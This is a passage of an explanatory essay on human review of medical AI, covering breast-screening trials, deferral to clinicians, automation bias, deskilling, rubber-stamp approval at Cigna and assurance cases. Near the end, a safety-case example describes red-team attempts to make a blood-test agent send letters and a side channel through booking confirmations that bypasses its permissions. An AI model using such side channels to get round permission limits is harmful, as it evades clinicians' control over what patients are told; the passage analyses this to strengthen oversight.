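A more important measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between a clear mammogram and the next screening round and tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which gives the trial's final results, reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or 82 cancers against 93. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers. The count is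 correct, but the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do far less reading without a large increase in interval cancers, but weak evidence that the software prevents any.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%. During screening and the following two years, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally ill. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Chance may explain part of the gap. The remaining extra cancers are either ones that doctors would have found at a later round, so the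 women were diagnosed earlier, or ones that would never have caused harm, so treatment could only injure the women. The higher sensitivity needs careful reading because both kinds count as successes. Follow-up over the next screening rounds should help to separate them.

At least one radiologist read every image, so the trial doesn't show how the software would perform alone. Gommers told ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the results do not support replacing health professionals. The trial also used one brand of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists in one country. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method anyway. In November 2026 England started a £10 million trial of AI in breast screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's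 *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Why adding a person can make things worse

On average, a person and a machine together do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies and found a loss of 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which is small but statistically significant. Combining the two improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better.

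A simple example suggests why. Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer to 10 yes-or-no questions out of 100. A less accurate doctor overrules it 15 times and is right 6 of those times. She corrects 6 of its mistakes but adds 9 of her own, so 13 answers are wrong instead of 10. Overruling helps only if she is right more than half the time she does it, which is difficult when the machine is the better judge. If she is the better judge, she can more easily tell which of its suggestions to ignore.

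Most of that evidence concerned older AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which includes language models, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 units better than people alone, but 0.35 units worse than whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and people checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

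Judging a doctor and machine together against the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, since a hospital may not know in advance which one is better. But a trial that only compares doctors with AI against doctors without it cannot show whether the pair does better than the machine alone. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise that its product improves doctors' performance even if the product would have done better without them. It would therefore be reasonable for a hospital to ask for the results of the doctor alone, the machine alone and the two together.

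### Doctors with and without language models

The evidence that AI assistance helps in diagnosis is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. Language models are used for the broader task of helping a doctor make sense of a patient's whole case, and the results so far are less consistent.

In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to work through written diagnostic cases using their normal reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives the adjusted difference as 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Just giving doctors access to the model did little to raise their scores. The same review describes a trial in which 92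 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case.

How the doctor and model work together may explain some of the difference. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, had the doctor and a customised GPT model each assess a case independently. The model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The gap between the model alone and the pairs was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that adding a clinician worsened the model's results, but it gives no sign of an improvement.

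The form of the advice matters too. In a radiology experiment published in 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer were 5 points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

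Pooling the trials does not yet help much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 for *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found ten eligible studies. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their combined result was compatible with anything from a severe drop in accuracy to a thirtyfold improvement. Assistance from a language model made clinical documents better written, but 26% to 36% still had factual errors.

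This evidence has two weaknesses, one that favours doctors and one that favours models. The models tested are now old, and a stronger model leaves a doctor fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to change for the worse. But most of the trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient, asked the right questions and left out what didn't matter. A score of 90% on such cases doesn't establish that a model could get the facts from a frightened man who plays down his chest pain. For now, the trials support using a model for a second opinion more than letting it decide, though they give no reason to think that having a doctor approve its answers makes them more accurate.

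### Which cases to pass on

A hospital does not have to give every patient to the same decision-maker. A machine with a 10% error rate may hardly ever be wrong about easy cases and often be wrong about hard ones, so it can keep the easy cases and defer the rest to a person. The rule is that the machine should decide a case when

machine's expected error cost < clinician's expected error cost + cost of asking.

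Asking the clinician takes up her time, delays this patient's care and keeps her from other patients. Suppose that all errors are equally bad, that she is wrong in 5% of cases, and that asking her is 2% as bad as an error. If an average error takes the hospital five hours to put right, 2% of that is six minutes.

| Case | Machine's error cost | Clinician's error cost plus asking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
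| Clear scan | 1% | 7% | Machine |
| Slightly blurred scan | 8% | 7% | Clinician |
| Rare condition | 30% | 7% | Clinician |

If the machine decided all three cases, the average loss would be equivalent to 0.13 errors per case. It would be 0.07 if the clinician decided them all, and 0.05 if the cases were split between the two.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the rare condition. The decision on the blurred scan is close, and small changes reverse it. At night, when one doctor covers several wards, the penalty for asking might rise to 4%, and the machine should then keep the scan because its 8% is lower than the clinician's total of 9%. The clinician's 5% error rate is also only an average. If she too finds blurred scans harder and is wrong about 12% of them, passing one to her brings the total to 14%, which is worse than the machine's 8%. A deferral rule therefore needs to account for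 which cases the person is likely to get wrong, as well as which ones the machine is.

### Learning to defer

The simplest deferral systems pass on any case in which the machine's confidence falls below a fixed level, without taking the person into account. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training the machine to take the person into account, and called this "learning to defer". In tests with simulated decision-makers, they found that it could make the combined decisions more accurate or fairer, even when these decision-makers were biased.

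*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the idea a firmer mathematical basis. Its system has a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which chooses whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The system learns from past cases where both the correct answer and the expert's answer are known. In the basic version, the best rejector passes a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. To train the two parts together, the method treats "defer" as another possible answer alongside the diagnoses, and gives credit for choosing it only when the expert got that case right.

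The cost of asking fits in easily. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring a case as

cost = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if she is right) + β,

where α is the weight of an expert's error and β is the fixed cost of asking. The three cases in the table use α = 1 and β = 0.02.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training an accurate classifier first, and then comparing its confidence with the expert's past accuracy, can fail. In their example there are two groups of cases, and the expert is always right about the larger one, partly because she has information that the machine lacks. A simple classifier trained on all the cases does badly on both groups because it has to fit both at once. If it is trained together with the rejector, which routes cases to the expert, it can be fitted to the smaller group while she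 handles the larger one. Large modern models have more capacity, so they may not have to do worse on one group to do better on another, but the expert will often still know things that the record does not contain. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on chest X-rays with simulated experts, which are very different from real radiologists who tire during a shift.

Hospitals also buy most of their software and can't retrain it. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is an add-on for such products. It needs the product's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for a set of past patients. From these it learns at which scores the clinician is more reliable than the product, and it then refers new patients with those scores to the clinician. It never uses the images. On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer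 false alarms than double reading without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

That test used opinions that radiologists had already given in ordinary work. A radiologist who receives only the doubtful images has a different job and may have a different error rate, so a hospital would have to measure her performance again on the cases the machine sends her. MASAI tested a simpler split in live screening. The software determined only whether one or two radiologists read the images, and the hospital reserved the single-reader images for radiologists with more than two years' experience.

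### When the machine's confidence is wrong

Deferral depends on the machine's estimate of its own error. Suppose the machine classifies the patient with the rare condition as ordinary and estimates its chance of error at 1%, when it is really 30%. It then keeps the case instead of deferring to the clinician, who would have been wrong only 5% of the time. Such mistakes are most likely with patients unlike those in the training data, and deferral matters most for these same patients.

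Developers check for this by measuring calibration, which is how closely the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration can look good on average but be poor for some patients. Suppose a machine estimates a 4% chance of error for each of 1,000 patients and is wrong about 40 of them. Its calibration looks perfect, but it is wrong about 2% of the patients in a group of 900 (18 errors) and 22% of the remaining 100 (22 errors). Under the rule above, with its limit of 7%, the machine keeps all 1,000 patients when it should have handed over the 100. A hospital can detect this only if it thinks of the right groups and checks calibration separately for each.

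Breast screening shows the limits of a risk score. In Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a newer version did better on screen-detected cancers, at 93.5%, but not on interval cancers, at 44.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would therefore have read the mammograms of more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer. Some of those tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time, so a second radiologist might not have found them either.

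### Who should do the splitting

A person could also choose which cases to hand to the machine, which seems closer to the spirit of human control. In image-classification experiments published in 2022, Andreas Fügener and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI passed the images it was unsure about to people, but not when people chose which images to pass to the AI. This was mainly because people were poor judges of which images they would get wrong, rather than because they distrusted the AI.

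Classifying photographs differs from medicine, and an experienced doctor may know her own weak points better. But doctors often don't find out about their mistakes, since a patient with a missed diagnosis may go to a different hospital. The newer review also provides some support, since Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

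Letting the machine sort the cases is compatible with the human control principle as Greene understood it, as long as people decide how it sorts them. The hospital can specify in the mandate how heavily to weigh a miss, a false alarm and a question to a clinician. The clinician can keep the right to take any case. The machine then chooses who decides each case, much as Greene's walking robot chooses where to put its feet.

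### What people are willing to hand over

Patients and staff may not want the arrangement with the lowest expected loss. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked American online workers about 100 tasks, from reading bedtime stories to diagnosing cancer. Participants chose between four options: (1) a person does the task alone, (2) a person leads and AI helps, (3) AI leads and a person helps, or (4) AI does everything. Option 2 was the most popular, and no task had an average close to 4.

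The averages for medical tasks, which participants were to imagine an expert doing for them, fall in a clear order.

| Illness | Diagnosis | Treatment plan | Explaining both to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Depression | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Cancer | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Each number is based on about five answers, so small differences mean little, and the survey predates chatbots that most people have now used. The reasons behind the answers may have changed less. In the survey about experts' tasks, willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the machine's ability (0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation), followed by trust that it would protect the participant's interests and share her values (0.52). Wanting an explanation was not clearly connected with willingness to delegate, and neither was the seriousness of a failure once Lubars and Tan had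 corrected for the number of comparisons.

The most popular option, in which a person leads and a machine helps, tends to lose accuracy when the machine is the better of the two. Patients may reasonably accept that loss to have a doctor in charge, but they can make that choice only if the hospital has measured the loss and tells them about it. The hospital can also divide the work by task. In the survey, respondents most resisted letting AI explain a cancer diagnosis, and a doctor can explain it even if a machine has read the scan.

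## Making human review effective

When a person leads and a machine helps, the machine often drafts something, such as a treatment plan, and a doctor approves it. Her approval protects the patient only if she would notice a bad plan and change it. That depends on what she knows, how much time she has and how the hospital has set up her job.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners wanted people to keep such control over lethal force but had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because somebody in the loop might just press a button whenever a light comes on, with no basis for deciding anything. They set two necessary conditions for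 meaningful control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if either were different. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was only detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

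Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She need not be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

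Suppose an AI drafts a treatment plan for a 75-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and recommends insulin injections instead of metformin, the usual first drug. Doctors avoid metformin in patients whose kidneys are failing, but this woman's kidneys are healthy. The system has learned to avoid the drug in old people because most of the old people in its data had weak kidneys. Its recommendation is right for most of them, but it is based on age instead of kidney function, much as the earlier classifier relied on snow.

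A hospital can test tracking by changing one fact at a time in an invented patient record. The plan should change if the patient's kidney function is worse, but not if her surname is different. Her own reasons count too, so it should also change if she says she wants to avoid injections. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the people and the machine together. A doctor can therefore make up for the software's failure to respond to such reasons by reading the record and restoring the metformin, but not by approving every plan.

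The doctor meets the tracing condition if she knows that the system handles kidney function badly and accepts that the patient may blame her for the result. If the hospital knew of the weakness and never told her, responsibility traces back to whoever signed the mandate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check possible. Few doctors could test a language model between appointments, so they have to rely on the hospital's tests, as a pilot relies on mechanics and inspectors.

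A system can meet both conditions and still pursue bad goals if the people who control it have bad goals. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) describes a related danger, the "labelling gap", in which people treat the label "meaningful human control" as proof that using a system is ethical.

Hille and colleagues found 42 health-related documents from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned the concept. Of these, 28 covered it in only a paragraph or two, and just eight mentioned tracking or tracing. They concluded that health care had no robust version of the idea, and proposed dividing the work into enabling, exercising and evaluating control. In the diabetes example, the developer and the hospital enable control by giving the doctor the facts, the time and the authority to change the plan. The doctor exercises control, and somebody else has to evaluate whether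 her review works. The documents contained very little about who that should be.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers evaluators a more practical definition. A reviewer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The first three make her morally responsible for the outcome, and fitting intentions mean that she also wants to do the job properly. A hospital could test the four conditions as follows.

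| Condition | What the doctor needs | A check the hospital can run |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the plan before it takes effect | Have her amend 20 test plans and see which version reaches the pharmacy |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the patient, the system and the risk | Put known errors into test plans and count how many she finds |
| Self-control | She is alert and free to act on her judgment | Compare the errors she finds in the first and last hours of a shift |
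| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm | See whether her pay, targets or other duties reward quick approval |

A doctor who fails the first check has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button connected to nothing. Self-control can fail even in a conscientious doctor, because watching a system that is nearly always right is dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. As for intentions, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from reviewing badly, but suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

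Making reviewers accountable can make their reviews better or worse. A doctor who expects to explain her decisions may pay closer attention. But if she has to record her reasons whenever she overrides the system, but not when she agrees with it, she may approve a doubtful plan. A hospital could reduce this risk by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals.

### When review adds errors

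A doctor can meet all four conditions reasonably well and still make the results worse. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Then

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

If the machine errs in 2% of cases, and the doctor catches half of those errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 3.94%, nearly twice the machine's own rate. In 10,000 cases, she corrects 100 of the machine's 200 errors but adds 294 of her own.

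Review reduces errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. For review to help with this machine, the doctor could wrongly override at most about 1% of the correct outputs. Catching more errors would not be enough, because even if she caught all 200, she would still add 294 by overriding correct outputs.

The same doctor's review would help with a worse machine. If the machine erred in 10% of cases, her review would reduce the final error rate to 7.7%. Her review lowers the error rate only if the machine errs in more than about 5.7% of cases. A hospital that upgrades its software can therefore make a helpful review harmful, even though the doctor works exactly as before.

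The formula counts all errors equally, but her review is well worth having if the errors she corrects would have killed patients and the errors she adds lead only to an extra blood test. In the 2% example, the corrected errors would have to be on average about three times as bad as the added ones for her review to be worthwhile.

### What wrong advice does to doctors

The assumption that a doctor catches half of the machine's errors may be too optimistic. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

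| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The table compares these results with those for correct suggestions, which may have helped the radiologists, so it does not measure how much worse they did than they would have alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the AI was simulated. Its high error rate could have affected the result in either direction, since radiologists who often see mistakes may become suspicious, while those who have used a good product for months may stop checking its suggestions.

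In a study from July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also fixated on the images slightly less often when using the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

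False alarms had no such effect. Where the AI marked something harmless, readers were right more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The problem in this small pilot was omission. A hospital that relies on radiologists to check the software might therefore set it to miss less and mark more. Reading would then take longer, since readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

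The result also undermines the idea that two readers are safer than one because each finds what the other missed. In the earlier calculation, where either the machine or the clinician could raise the alarm, the machine missed 100 sick patients and the clinician found 80 of them. If seeing the machine's answer first reduced her sensitivity to 39%, she would find only 39.

Doctors who use language models have a similar weakness, even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of training on AI. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This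 group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three altered ones was probably larger.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors. When a model makes a mistake by itself, other models may share it, and the light would then be green for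 a wrong recommendation.

Simply explaining the AI's answer is a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when patients most need human review.

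Most of this evidence comes from experiments with an unusual number of errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

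### Do doctors lose their skills?

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the work herself. The best-known evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) on days without it in the three months after.

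A fall of six percentage points in three months is large for such experienced doctors, and other changes may explain part of it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex, but they compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Even on days with the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. In randomised trials such software has raised detection by about eight points, so a rate below the original 28.4% suggests the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

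Two other studies did not find a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
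| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's results changed significantly. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is uncertain enough that their rate could have fallen to roughly 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which might be the first ones a doctor who has lost some skill would miss.

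In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges that the doctors worked at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it, perhaps because the software draws their attention to trivial growths. Patients were not randomly assigned, so those with more worrying symptoms may have been more likely to have a colonoscopy without AI, which could also explain the difference.

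It is not yet clear whether AI erodes doctors' skills, and three months of data from Poland are too few to predict what happens over a career. A hospital that expects doctors to check the AI, or to take over when it fails, can schedule regular sessions without AI and record the results. These sessions keep doctors in practice, and the results would show any decline in their skills.

### Approval as a formality

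Unlike the doctors in the experiments, some reviewers have almost no time to look at each case. In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna were refusing claims in batches. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Internal spreadsheets obtained by ProPublica showed that over two months, doctors refused 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

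The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes the company as categorically rejecting this account and saying that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. The system is more than a decade old, so the case concerns conventional software rather than modern AI, but the doctors' position resembles that of anyone who approves a machine's output in bulk. They had causal power because they could have refused to sign, but they could not learn anything about the patient in one second. A Cigna doctor, Debby Day, later told ProPublica that her bosses cared more about speed than about being right, and the company tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on decisions. If that is accurate, the pressure to work quickly also gave doctors a reason not to read the claims.

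Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human review encourage this kind of arrangement. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that a person keeps discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. His argument runs as follows:

1. These rules assume that people can detect and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
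2. Most of the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably.
3. The rules nevertheless make officials and the public feel safe about using algorithms that are flawed.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the decision, who had little power, and not on those who chose the system.

The rules may therefore do more harm than having none, because without them somebody would have to defend the algorithm itself. Green cites a Wisconsin court that let judges use a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld a sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm what a judge has already decided, and that a score has to influence sentences if it is supposed to improve them.

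The argument depends most on premise 2. Green drew mostly on courts, policing and laboratory experiments, and his own paper includes an exception: child welfare staff in one American county overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Chen's readers were also good at dismissing false alarms, so people's ability to correct a machine depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Swedish breast screening also counts against the broad claim that review cannot work, because researchers tested the radiologists and the software together and the combination did well. Green's argument is strongest against untested review, which probably accounts for most human review.

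He wants to keep people involved, but proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs the algorithm and give evidence that the planned form of review works. The public would examine and approve both before the agency used the algorithm. A hospital could likewise test its reviewers before relying on them.

### Designing and testing the review

The most direct way to test human review is to plant errors. The hospital adds a few plans with known mistakes to the doctor's ordinary queue and removes them before they can reach a patient. This measures *c*, the share of errors she catches, and probably keeps her more alert, because she knows to expect mistakes. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If a whole department catches 100 of 200, the range narrows to 43–57%, so the results are better for judging the review than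 for ranking doctors.

The hospital also has to measure *w*, the share of correct outputs that doctors wrongly override. A second doctor can examine a sample of overridden cases without knowing which version came from the machine. In the 2% example, nearly three out of four overrides made the plan worse. Hospitals may be tempted to skip this check if they take overrides as proof that the review is working.

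An independent first reading counters automation bias by having the doctor record her own opinion before she sees the machine's, so the machine's opinion cannot anchor her. Sterz and colleagues note that people like systems less when they have to think first. An independent reading also saves no time, because the doctor does the whole job herself. It may also lose some of the benefit of good advice, since the clinicians who worked with a customised GPT model scored slightly higher when they saw its opinion first. It is therefore best for decisions where a wrong answer is hard to reverse, and for the kinds of cases the machine is known to miss.

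A minimum reading time would have exposed the problem at Cigna immediately. The software can block approval until the doctor has opened the record, and flag any approval made faster than a person could read it. This stops the worst abuse, but it can't ensure that doctors read carefully, and a doctor with 200 plans to approve will learn to open the record and look away. A minimum reading time therefore has to be combined with a cap on workload. If a proper review takes five minutes and a doctor can concentrate on reviewing for three hours a day, she can review 36 plans a day, so a hospital that sends her 200 can't expect her to review most of them properly.

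When there are too many cases for doctors to review each one properly, the hospital can have them review a sample. Suppose it has 10,000 plans a month and 50 hours of doctors' time. Doctors can spend 18 seconds on every plan or five minutes on each of 600. The 600 should include the cases that are riskiest for patients and a random selection of the rest. If the hospital selected only plans to which the machine assigned low confidence, the review would miss errors made with high confidence.

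Reviewing a sample of the system's plans reveals patterns, such as withholding metformin from older patients, but it doesn't help a patient whose plan is outside the sample. Sampling therefore suits decisions the hospital can correct later, but not irreversible ones such as withdrawing a ventilator. It is also not an option where the law requires a clinician to review each case, as California does when insurers refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers there must hire enough doctors to review every refusal or refuse fewer claims.

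These measures answer Green's objection only if a failed test has consequences. If reviewers add more harm than they remove and better conditions do not help, the hospital should stop using the machine or, where the law allows it and the machine's own error rate is acceptable, let it decide without review within a narrow mandate. Because a doctor with 18 seconds per plan cannot answer for the result, the person who sets the workload and targets should be held responsible.

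## Arguing that the system is aligned

If a hospital lets a machine make decisions without review, it needs some other reason to believe the machine will serve its patients. Under the Asilomar principle on value alignment, designers should supply that reason by building systems whose goals and behaviour can be assured to align with human values. Yoshua Bengio thought "assured" was too strong. He may have been right about some systems and not others, because the word can mean anything from a mathematical proof to a promise to do one's best.

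### What "assured" can mean

The mandate for the insulin pump allows at most 2 units of correction insulin in any hour. Suppose a program keeps a record, *D*, of the correction insulin given in the past 60 minutes and reduces each new dose to

dose = min(requested dose, 2 − *D*).

After each dose, the total for the past hour is at most *D* + (2 − *D*) = 2 units, whatever the dosing algorithm requested. This is a proof, so it covers situations that nobody tested. But it assumes that the clock is right, the record survives a restart and the pump delivers what the program commands. It also can't establish that 2 units is safe for this patient. Compliance with the mandate's other limit, which stops insulin when glucose is likely to fall too low, is harder to prove because "likely" depends on a forecast.

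Nobody can prove that an image classifier recognises diabetic eye disease, because nobody can define the disease in terms of pixels. But each patient either has the disease or doesn't, so researchers can count the classifier's errors and calculate how much chance might have affected the count. The trial of IDx-DR, for example, reported the classifier's sensitivity with a margin of error. This statistical confidence applies to the version tested and to patients and photographs like those in the trial.

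A language model is harder to assure because a patient can type anything, the answer can run to several pages, and experts may disagree about what a good answer would be. Developers can still measure specific behaviors, such as how often the model tells test patients to stop taking insulin, although they need a great many trouble-free cases to show that a failure is rare. No single measurement captures whether the model serves patients' values. The best assurance available is a reasoned case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that other people can challenge, and without one the hospital can only trust that the developer did its best.

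| System | Strongest assurance available | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based dosing limit | Proof that the program never exceeds the limit | Whether the limit suits the patient and the equipment works |
| Image classifier | Statistical confidence in its error rates | Patients, cameras and versions unlike those in the trial |
| Language model | A reasoned case, with statistics for narrow claims | Behaviour in situations that nobody tested |

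Many products combine these. If a language model advises on insulin but a fixed program limits every dose, the developer can prove that the model will never cause a dose above the limit. The developer then has less to establish in the reasoned case.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim, an argument for it, evidence and any rebuttals. Assurance cases about safety are called safety cases. Six British industries already use them, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to advanced AI.

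The agent that follows up blood tests gives a simple example. The clinic lets it book repeat tests by itself but only draft letters.

- Claim: the agent will not tell a patient that she may have a serious disease before a doctor has approved the message.
- Argument: the agent could only tell her in a letter, and it has no permission to send letters.
- Evidence: staff tried 200 times to make a test version send a letter, and it never did.
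- Rebuttal: the booking system automatically sends each patient a confirmation, which includes whatever the agent typed under "reason for test". That could be "to rule out leukaemia".

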